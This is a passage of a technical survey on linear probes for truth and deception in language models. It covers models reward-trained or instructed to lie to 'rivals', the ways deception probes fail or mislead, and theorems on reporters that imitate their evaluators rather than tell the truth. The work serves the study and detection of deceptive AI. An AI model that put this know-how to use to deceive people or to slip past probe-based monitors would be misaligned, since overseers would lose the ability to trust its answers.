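Suppose a model must report a yes-or-no fact truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. Let *T* be the truth and *P* the prescribed answer, each coded as +1 or −1, with both values equally common for allies and for rivals. Each label then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so their correlation is the average of *T* × *P*. This product is +1 in every ally context and −1 in every rival context. If a share *q* of the contexts involve allies, then

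correlation = *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1

| Share of ally contexts | Correlation | Accuracy on truth of a probe that reads the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0% | −1 | 0% |

If every training example involves an ally, the labels for truth and the prescribed answer are identical, so training cannot separate them. Using only rivals doesn't help, because the labels are then opposites and a probe for one is the reversed probe for the other. An equal mixture makes the labels uncorrelated. Training still favors truth somewhat when 90% of the examples involve allies, but a probe that reads the prescribed answer loses only 10 points of accuracy.

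### The ally and rival game

Jayabahu tested this in the access-flag game described earlier. Each trial has four labels: the truth, the prescribed answer, the prescribed letter and the model's actual answer. If the model answered with the digit, the output word would always match the prescribed answer. The game instead uses a new letter code for every trial, and the correlation between the two ranged from −0.05 to −0.01 in the main experiments.

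Some models learned to deceive through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Answers to an ally earned +1 if truthful and −1 if false, while answers to a rival earned +1.5 if false and −2 if truthful. A model that lies to everyone still averages +0.25, which may help explain why only Gemma-2-9B learned both to tell allies the truth and to deceive rivals with the original training recipe. Other models learned to do both after changes to the rewards or the training settings. A second group of models received only an instruction to deceive rivals, without this training.

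The probes used logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the prompt. One probe learned the truth labels from ally trials only, and another from both kinds of trial. Jayabahu then scored both probes on new rival trials.

A short proof shows what the ally-only probe can reveal. On ally trials the labels for truth and prescribed answer are identical, so training on either gives the same probe and the same scores. On rival trials each label is the opposite of the other. Suppose the probe gives scores of 1 and 3 to two rival trials whose flag is 1, and scores of 2 and 4 to two whose flag is 0. A true 1 outscores a true 0 in one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answers are reversed, so the same scores rank them correctly in the other three pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. In general,

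AUROC for prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

with ties counting as half. A truth probe that scores near 0 on rival trials is therefore also an excellent probe for the prescribed answer.

### Results at the final layer

| Model | Source of the deception | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe, AUROC for truth | Mixed probe, AUROC for truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, average of three training runs | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
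| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | Rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed probe shows that the flag's value was still present in the same activations that yielded the 0.006, so that result alone does not show that training taught Gemma to hide or discard the truth.

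The mixed probe also differs from a sign-reversed ally-only probe, because it has to score truth correctly for both allies and rivals. Truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, so no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role can match truth in both cases. The activations must therefore contain more than those two features. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' directions at the final layer was 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions.

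The last two models in the table told rivals the same value whatever the flag was. About half of their answers were therefore false by chance, which looked like lying. Their ally-only probes still ranked truth correctly, so label agreement in training does not determine which feature a probe will follow. Jayabahu recommends reporting deception rates separately for each value of the flag, which would expose such constant answers.

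The comparison has several limits. Some of the mixed probe's improvement may come from extra data, because it learned from about 700 examples and the ally-only probe from about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The mixed probe also needed rival trials with truth labels, which nobody would have for a model whose deception is still undiscovered. When a model plays perfectly, its actual answer always matches the prescribed one, so the results cannot show which of the two an inverted probe follows. All the main results come from a game with one-letter answers.

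### Instructions as labels for lying

The same problem affects deception probes trained on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other to deceive. The training label records which instruction the prompt contained, but a monitor needs to know whether the model lied. If the model lies at rate *h* under the honest instruction and *d* under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, the two labels agree on a share

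½[(1 − *h*) + *d*]

of the trials that call for a lie under the deceptive instruction. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of these trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on ½(0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5%. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so the labels agreed completely.

This formula also gives the number of trials a test needs. Collecting 25 trials on which the labels disagree takes about 500 trials if the labels agree on 95%, and 2,500 if they agree on 99%. If they always agree, no number is enough. Jayabahu tested instruction probes on cases where Gemma disobeyed, using two wordings absent from training. The probes ranked lying above truth-telling with an AUROC of 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for the other. A probe that detects the instruction may therefore be useless for detecting lies.

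### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare prompts often train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu examined this practice with 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, ranging from a hint to an absolute order. Every version used the same Llama-3.1-8B model and a game with plain digits. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and applied it unchanged to the other 14 versions. For comparison, Jayabahu also refitted a probe for each version.

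The refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, and the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under the instruction with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. The usual check, accuracy on new examples of the kind used in training, could not have revealed this difference. Two instructions produced almost identical rates of lying, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 under the first and 0.080 under the second.

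In this case the apparent loss of truth came from refitting the probe, since a fixed direction still recovered it. The activations did change with the instruction, and from layer 16 they changed more on rival trials than on ally trials for all 14 versions. Freezing a probe is not always better, because it tests only whether one direction transfers and can miss information that a refitted probe would find in another direction. In a version of the game where the model had to infer the bit, a frozen mixed probe from the original game fell to 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

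### A bit that the model must infer

Because the original prompt states the flag's value, the mixed probe might be reading a retained copy of that digit. In the inferred version, the prompt might instead say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the flag is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, which makes the flag 0. Other prompts use "more than", so the flag's value depends on both which queue is longer and which rule applies, and a weighted sum of these two facts cannot give it.

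On a Gemma model instructed to deceive, mixed probes did no better than guessing up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. A stated bit was readable by layer 4. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes could perfectly recover which queue was longer and what the rule was, but the bit that follows from them was still unreadable. This is good evidence that the probes at later layers read the result of a computation instead of a copied word. A probe trained on two of the four prompt templates, then frozen, scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards.

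In a control experiment, every training prompt used the same rule, so the bit depended only on which queue was longer. A probe could read the bit at layer 8. When the rule was reversed, the frozen probe scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 because it had learned the position of the larger number.

The inferred version does not reproduce the main result in full. In three attempts, reward training never produced a model that lied about an inferred bit only to rivals. In one run, the instructed Gemma lied on 54.5% of rival trials and answered only 73.3% of ally trials correctly.

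### Steering with the two probe directions

A probe can recover information that the model does not use, so Jayabahu tested for use by adding each probe's direction to the activation just before the answer and counting truthful answers to rivals. With nothing added, the instructed Gemma answered truthfully on 41.9% of the rival trials whose true bit was 1. The mixed probe read truth better than the ally-only probe, but its direction had less effect on the answers. Adding different amounts of the mixed direction at layer 32 moved the rate between 36.5% and 52.4%, while the ally-only direction moved it between 16.1% and 92.9%. On the reward-trained Gemma, the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation.

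When the true bit was 0, the mixed direction never made the instructed Gemma answer truthfully. In the inferred version, steering with the ally-only direction tended to make answers more truthful for one value of the bit and less truthful for the other. A general push towards answering "1" would have this effect, and a change to the model's representation of the bit might too. Adding the same vector on every trial cannot distinguish these two explanations.

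Jayabahu also removed the mixed probe's direction. The model's behaviour did not change, but a newly trained probe still recovered the bit perfectly from what remained. The removal did not delete the information, so the unchanged behaviour is not evidence that the model does not use it.

### Models with keyword-triggered errors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that ally-only probes, trained only in contexts where a model was truthful, often still tracked truth in contexts where it was not. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly in Alice's contexts and make systematic errors in Bob's, as in the VINC-S trial. In Bob's contexts, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, or takes a region's largest city for its capital. Alice and Bob agree on some questions, so Bob's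 answers are not simply the reverse of Alice's.

The hardest test changed two things at once. The probes learned from Alice's easiest questions, the bottom quarter by a measure such as the size of the numbers, and the researchers then applied them to Bob's hardest quarter. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers and the model may be untruthful on the rest. The measure of success is the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

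(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor from one trained with Bob's labels in his contexts. On hard questions, the ceiling was 0.87 and the floor was 0.53. The best probe scored 0.79, which recovers about three quarters of the gap.

| Method | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
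|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

The two label-free methods did worse when trained on all the data, which is their intended use. On Bob's hard questions, contrast-consistent search then recovered only 15% of the gap and PCA 36%. Adding untruthful contexts without labels does not give a method a basis for choosing one feature over another.

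In Alice's contexts the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the training labels cannot explain why the probes followed the correct answer. The choice of layer probably explains it. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output. The model may first work out whether a statement is correct and only later combine this with the name to choose its output. If so, a middle-layer probe could not pick up the output by mistake, because the model would not have computed it yet. Jayabahu's ally-only probes fit this pattern. In the models whose final-layer probes ranked truth backwards, probes on earlier layers ranked it perfectly.

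Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe achieved 95% of the best above-chance performance on the kind of data it was trained on. This rule requires no examples of Bob's errors, but it assumes that the output feature appears in a later layer than the truth feature, which might not hold for a different model or task.

Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts also tended to keep predicting Bob's labels in Alice's contexts. The models apparently represented both sets of answers whichever name was in the prompt, which counts against the hypothesis that a model represents a persona's knowledge only when that persona is present. But Alice is always right in these datasets, so a feature for what Alice would say fits the results as well as a feature for truth. Distinguishing the two would require changing what a persona believes without changing the facts,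 as later persona experiments do.

The benchmark also tested a detector that flags unusual activations without learning from any untruthful examples. It combined the probe scores from all layers and measured how far each new question's scores were from the usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. They did worse on datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests that the detectors were responding to the change in behaviour and not only to the name.

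Mallen and colleagues point out that their benchmark does not cover the possibility that a model never uses its knowledge of the truth to answer, and instead relies on some other mechanism that gives correct answers wherever people can check. Truth and that mechanism would then agree on every available label, in every layer.

### Correct answers that the model rejects

The model's own judgement of an answer is another rival to correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by collecting cases where they disagreed. Four open models with up to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, with eight attempts at each question. When a model gave both correct and incorrect answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether the answer was correct. Lu counted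 only confident verdicts, and took the activations from the end of the answer, before the request for a verdict.

The informative cases are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A probe for correctness should score the rejected correct answers higher, while a probe for self-judgement should score the endorsed wrong answers higher. Using only correctness labels, Lu computed a direction from one subject by subtracting the average activation of wrong answers from that of correct ones, then tested it on these cases from the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874.

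Lu then tried to remove the influence of self-judgement from the correctness direction by calculating the difference between correct and wrong answers separately for endorsed and rejected answers, and averaging the two differences. To get a self-judgement direction with correctness balanced, Lu calculated the difference between endorsed and rejected answers separately for correct and wrong answers, and averaged those.

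| Direction | Label it should predict | AUROC on conflicts in the other subject |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, with self-judgement balanced | Correctness | 0.167 to 0.441 |
| Self-judgement, with correctness balanced | Self-judgement | 0.572 to 0.928 |

The correctness and self-judgement labels are opposites on the conflict cases, so the correctness direction scores 0.559 to 0.833 when measured against self-judgement. Even with balanced training data, the direction still followed the model's own judgement in a new subject. The pattern persisted on two other question sets and after controls for answer length and probability.

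These results are less surprising than they first appear. The model's verdict is wrong in every conflict case, so a probe can follow correctness only if the activations contain relevant information that the verdict did not use. This sometimes happens with maths problems, where a correctness direction for Llama-3.1-8B did better than chance on conflicts within the same subject. Because the conflict cases were selected, they do not show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. The model's judgement may be the better target for detecting lies, since a lie departs from what the speaker believes, but a probe that follows it will repeat the model's mistakes on questions that people cannot answer. Lu adds that the verdict may reflect commitment to an answer already given as well as an assessment of whether it is right.

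### Interventions for each rival feature

The table applies the design rule to the eight rival features described at the start, and adds self-judgement and the labeller's belief. Each row describes a way to change the relation between truth and one rival, and the last column gives an example of what that change leaves unresolved.

| Rival feature | Intervention that separates it from truth | What is held fixed | What stays confounded |
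|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Add a negated version of every statement | Names and topic | Truth and common human belief |
| Output word | Draw a new answer code for every trial | The fact and the speaker | Truth and the prescribed answer, if every speaker is an ally |
| Prescribed answer | Change the speaker from ally to rival | The fact and the answer code | Truth and a copy of the fact stated in the prompt |
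| Speaker's opinion | Attach an opinion to each question at random | The question and its answer | The opinion and the repetition of its wording |
| Persona's outlook | Give a character a false private belief, without asking the model to voice it | The question | Truth and the ordinary assistant's belief |
| Plausibility | Put worked examples with wrong answers before the question | The question and its answer | Plausibility and an implied request for wrong answers |
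| Common human belief | Add misconceptions, with labels from specialists | The form of the question | Truth and the specialists' belief |
| Prominence | Insert a distracting feature at random | The statement | Truth and any prominent feature that nobody varied |
| Model's self-judgement | Select correct answers it rejects and wrong answers it endorses | The question | Self-judgement and whatever makes an answer seem familiar or fluent |
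| Labeller's belief | Add questions that labellers get wrong, with answers from a better source | The form of the question | Truth and the better source's belief |

Researchers select some of these contexts instead of creating them through interventions. Editing a prompt can't turn a statement into a common misconception, so researchers have to find statements that already are, and those may also be unusual in other ways. Attaching opinions and answer codes at random avoids this problem because it makes them independent of the question's other properties.

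The rows also need to be combined. In Jayabahu's game, random codes separate the output letter from the prescribed answer, but only rival trials separate the prescribed answer from truth. If the game had used plain digits, the output word would still have matched the prescribed answer on every trial. Datasets in which a user expects a false answer, as in fiction, would separate truth from the prescribed answer in more natural conversations.

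### The labeller's belief

Researchers can build contexts in which truth disagrees with most of its rivals, because they know the truth independently. The labeller's belief is harder to separate from truth, because the labels record that belief. Any mistakes in the labels then count as evidence for the wrong feature, as in the earlier example of annotators who mislabel 5% of statements.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this problem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI system considers most probable. Their "evaluation simulator" is the human simulator described earlier, extended to any kind of evaluator.

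The first theorem covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. Suppose a system learns to judge whether code is correct, and the engineer who grades it always overlooks one kind of bug. The system loses reward whenever it reports that bug, but it never loses reward by predicting the engineer's verdict. Any system that earns the most reward however circumstances change must therefore be the evaluation simulator.

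The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An honest system and a simulator can then earn the same reward throughout training, and a training procedure that doesn't favour one optimal system over another may produce either. The theorem does not establish how likely the simulator is, and it does not cover procedures that inspect a system's internal computation or favour one mechanism over another. Similarly, a probe trained only to match labels may learn either of two features that fit those labels equally well. The middle-layer results of Mallen and colleagues show that restricting which layers the probe uses can sometimes favour the right feature.

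Christiano and colleagues considered how to build training data in which labellers know more than the people a simulator would imitate. In their diamond example, a human operator could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the footage. If the operator exploited one of a hundred software flaws, an observer who thought of only three others would find nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would give the wrong answer and lose reward. A reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all hundred flaws, would give the right answer, but it would still fail when the system exploits a physical effect that no human understands.

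The next proposal is for AI assistants to teach the operator new science, so that the labels cover such effects too. But explaining everything that a predictor has learned might take far more computation than training it did. Another proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might contain no variable corresponding to "diamond", in which case people could use it to label only the footage. Each proposal gives the labellers more knowledge, and the counterexample to each is a reporter that simulates the better-informed labellers.

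A more limited test is possible today. Researchers can recruit non-expert labellers, or withhold information from labellers, while experts keep a separate answer key. Mallen and colleagues describe a related approach called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the labellers and less than the experts. Researchers can train a probe on the labellers' answers, then test it on yes-or-no questions that the labellers got wrong. On these questions the truth is the opposite of what the labellers believe, so the two AUROCs again add up to one. An AUROC near 1 for truth would show that the probe does not simply reproduce the labellers' beliefs, but not whether it tracks the truth or what the experts believe.

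*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of the evaluator during training, and the model's context indicates how reliable the evaluator is. After training, the context calls for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, better than any in the training data. Different evaluators make different mistakes, which gives training some of the variation that invariance methods need. If all the evaluators share a mistake, no training example shows the model that a better evaluator would avoid it.

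Later observations can also provide better labels. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its existence and position from the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, and his observation corrected the calculated position by about one degree. Researchers could record a probe's scores and the labellers' answers before an observation settles a question, then compare both with the result. They would need questions that the labellers get wrong and the model has already worked out correctly to separate truth from the labellers' belief.

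## How truth directions change with wording, instructions and subject matter

A probe that distinguishes truth from similar features in one set of contexts may fail in another. Researchers check this by training a probe with correct labels in one setting, then testing it with different wording, instructions or subject matter. Many probes fail these tests. A failure may mean that the model has no single truth direction, as some researchers infer, but the probe may also have learned a different feature from its training data, or the new context may have changed what the model represents as true.

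### Negation

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They find that true and false statements differ along two directions in activation space. The difference along a general truth direction *g* has the same sign whether or not the statements contain "not", while the difference along a second direction *n* reverses in negated statements.

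| Statement | Truth | Activation, relative to the average for its type |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | true | *g* + *n* |
| Madrid is the capital of Germany | false | −*g* − *n* |
| Madrid is not the capital of Germany | true | *g* − *n* |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | false | −*g* + *n* |

A difference-in-means probe trained on the affirmative statements has the direction *g* + *n*, apart from scale. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false is

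(*g* + *n*) · [(*g* − *n*) − (−*g* + *n*)] = 2(|*g*|² − |*n*|²)

where |*g*| and |*n*| are the lengths of the two vectors. The probe therefore ranks negated statements correctly if *g* is longer than *n*, and backwards if it is shorter. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements adds *g* + *n* to *g* − *n*, so *n* cancels and only the general direction remains.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on the general truth direction, *g*. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), it combines a statement's score along this direction with its score along another direction, which detects negation. They trained it on simple statements, but it detected a model's lies in 52 more realistic scenarios with about 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*,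 Bürger and colleagues acknowledged that *g* might combine other features. If one of those features reversed in French text, for example, the classifier could fail there as earlier probes failed on negation.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 7, *n* accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and *g* for about 10%. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 *g* accounted for more than *n*. As the formula above predicts, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked the negated versions in reverse in early layers, with an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, and generalised well from the middle layers onwards. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing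 rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth. A researcher who examined only layer 7 could wrongly conclude that affirmative and negated statements share no truth direction.

### Typos, word order and translation

Other changes of wording remove information that negation leaves intact. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into Yoda's word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested a new probe on each altered dataset, using over 2,000 probes across ten models. A low score therefore means the probe could not separate true from false statements even after training on the new wording.

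On Llama 3.1 8B, every method scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. Accuracy fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, measured by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the wording a lower probability. Translation lowered accuracy considerably without a measurable rise in perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the accuracy of a small neural-network probe, which supports the view that earlier failures on negation came from the trained probe rather than from missing information.

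The researchers also gave the model six worked examples and asked it whether each statement was true. As perplexity rose, the accuracy of its answers fell faster than that of the probes. This suggests that the model often failed to recognise the altered statements as facts it knew. Statements were no more robust when the model had correctly answered the questions they were based on. But it had answered those questions in their original wording, so this result does not show that it still knew the answers after the alteration.

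The effect of model size is harder to interpret. The neural-network probe lost accuracy fastest on the largest model tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the models' own verdicts became slightly more robust with size. The larger model may have stored its knowledge in a form that was harder for this probe to learn. The statements were also partly artificial, since users rarely scatter punctuation through their sentences. Machine translation may also have changed the meaning of some statements.

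### Instructions to judge correctness

Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with prompts that asked for a judgement. The main prompt put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes trained with and without this instruction had very different directions in early and middle layers, almost at right angles for simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and". Probes trained on bare statements were also less accurate on statements with the instruction. The drop was severe in some layers for simple facts, and large across layers for statements that required counting.

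In control prompts, requesting a judgement was not enough to produce this change. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer", the probe pointed in nearly the same direction as it did for bare statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Putting "Answer:" after a meaningless opening sentence also moved the direction, but less than putting it after a request for a judgement.

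A plausible explanation is that the model has prepared a verdict after "Answer", and the probe detects that verdict. In this format a true statement always calls for "yes", so truth and the prescribed answer match on every example. The probe probably detects something more general than a single output word, because its directions were similar whether the prompt asked for "yes" or "no" or for "TRUE" or "FALSE". A shared verdict would also help explain why probes trained on two-step arithmetic did poorly on facts about cities without instructions but scored 0.96 on average with them. Facts and sums have little in common except that both lead to a positive or negative verdict. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' outputs, so this explanation remains untested. Random answer codes, as in Jayabahu's game, would separate the verdict from the output word, and instructions to answer falsely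 would separate the verdict from truth.

### Instructions to be honest or deceptive

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied deception probes whose training labels, like those of Jayabahu's instruction probes, record only whether the prompt called for honesty or deception. The model received the same factual statement under both prompts. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the activations came from fragments such as "The blue whale is the". Because these fragments are neither true nor false, the probes could learn the effect of the instruction but not the truth of the statement.

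The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, so they would change with a different selection of prompts. Still, the similar results on two models are good evidence that the wording of the instruction largely determines what such a probe detects.

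The standard pair of prompts gave an AUROC of only 0.374 on a test in which the model knew the facts but had an incentive to lie. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. Across ten test sets, the standard probe averaged 0.689. Choosing the best prompts for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose them. The best single probe chosen on separate data averaged 0.721.

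In one of the errors, a model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. It truthfully answered a question about known software problems, but the standard probe classified the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, in which case its output would reflect the answer the role prescribes. A probe trained on prompts about outright lies classified the same response correctly.

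The environment also changes when a model deceives spontaneously, without being instructed to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on instructed deception performed worse on spontaneous deception than probes trained on it. The probes also detected little sign of spontaneous deception at the end of the prompt, before the model began its response. In instructed deception, the prompt already contains the instruction by that point, so a probe trained there could score well by detecting the instruction alone.

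### Added context and longer conversations

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how background text changes the representation of a single statement. They told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, sometimes after reading a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation that preceded a false response from the one that preceded a true response. They then measured the angle between the vector obtained with the passage and the one obtained without it.

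The angle between the vectors was roughly 90 degrees in early layers and much smaller in the middle layers. In later layers it either levelled off or grew again. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge moved the vectors more than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory passages produced an angle 13 to 22 degrees larger than random text did, depending on the kind of random text. Passages that agreed produced an angle between 10 degrees smaller and 2 degrees larger than random text did.

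These vectors may capture the difference between the instructions to support and to refute a statement, as well as truth. When a statement is true, the true response supports it and the false response refutes it. When it is false, the roles reverse, so the difference between the instructions has the opposite sign. Averaging the vectors over equal numbers of true and false statements would cancel this difference, but Adarsh and colleagues calculated an angle for each statement and averaged the angles. The context may therefore have moved the representation of "support" and "refute" as well as that of truth.

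The position of a lie in a conversation also affects how well truth directions transfer. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. The last activation in a longer conversation may mostly reflect what followed the lie.

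### Statements that require several steps

The experiments by Poulis and colleagues also show how transfer depends on the work needed to judge a statement. A model can check "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" by recalling two facts, but it has to count when the list is longer. Probes scored close to 1 with two cities and about 0.8 with three, four or five, even when they were trained on lists of the same length.

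A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations for longer lists contained information about truth that the first probe missed. In arithmetic, however, even a probe trained and tested on three-step calculations scored only 0.59 when the prompt instructed the model to judge correctness. The model may not have computed whether the calculations were correct, which would leave no judgement for a probe to detect.

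### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of subjects in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that a model can have some truth directions that work in nearly every domain, some that work in only one, and some in between. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B with existing tests of insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-played lying, along with the following data.

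| Domain | Example or set-up | What counts as honest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" | A true statement |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" | A true statement |
| Logical | "99 < 100" | A true statement |
| Fictional | "Peter Pan can fly" | A statement that is true in the story |
| Ethical | A judgement of whether telling a jury the correct information is wrong | A judgement that matches common moral opinion |
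| Sycophantic lying | A user who claims expertise suggests an answer to a science question | The answer the model gave without the user's suggestion |
| Inverted expectations | The prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest | A false statement, because the user expects one |

In the sycophancy data, the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest examples, but it departs from its original answer only in the dishonest ones. A probe therefore cannot distinguish the two by detecting agreement.

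Probes scored above 0.95 in the domain they were trained on, and those trained on any one of the first five domains transferred well to the other four. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying and inverted expectations. True statements count as lies in the inverted expectations dataset, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 there, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score 1. A score near 0.55 means the probes tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on the first five domains. Reversing its sign would give about 0.72, so it had partly learned literal truth with the labels swapped.

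A probe trained on all the domains together performed well in each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist even though training on one domain often fails to find them.

**Similarity between probes.** To explain the pattern of transfer, the researchers compared the directions of the probes. Ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to every direction in activation space, including those along which activations hardly vary. They used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes this variation into account:

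similarity = (*w*ₐᵀ Σ *w*ᵦ) / √[(*w*ₐᵀ Σ *w*ₐ)(*w*ᵦᵀ Σ *w*ᵦ)]

Here *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary along each direction. Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the probes are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, but the formula gives (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The probes differ only in the sign of their second weight, and activations vary little along that axis, so both probes give most items similar scores.

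Across pairs of domains, this measure predicted transfer with an *R*² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The result is less surprising given that the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect in the test domain, another with highly correlated scores will also do well there. The measure also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it cannot predict transfer to a domain without labels. It does show that probes at right angles may still have highly correlated scores. The near-right angles that Poulis and colleagues found under instructions are therefore weaker evidence of a change than the drop in transfer.

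**Erasure.** The researchers next trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until they had five general directions. They then removed directions shared by only some of the domains and trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the directions these probes found were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

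Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate features, as Fabien Roger's twenty accurate probes showed for contrast-consistent search. A second experiment gives better evidence that truth has separate directions in different domains. The researchers erased all the linear information about truth in one domain, which reduced probes there to guessing. Retrained probes still worked almost perfectly in the other domains, but transferred to only some of them. If every domain had relied on a single direction, the erasure would have reduced probes to guessing in all of them. Some of the domain-specific directions may still reflect how the data were written, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the true and false statements.

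Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B used these directions by adding them to its activations, a method called steering. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as two people's names, and measured the logarithm of the correct answer's probability divided by the wrong one's. Domain-specific directions raised this value by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, a relative fall of about 7%.

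The researchers suggest that general directions may be good for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour. However, the test favoured directions learned from facts. The general direction also came partly from sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. All the effects were small, and most were changes in the model's confidence in answers it already preferred.

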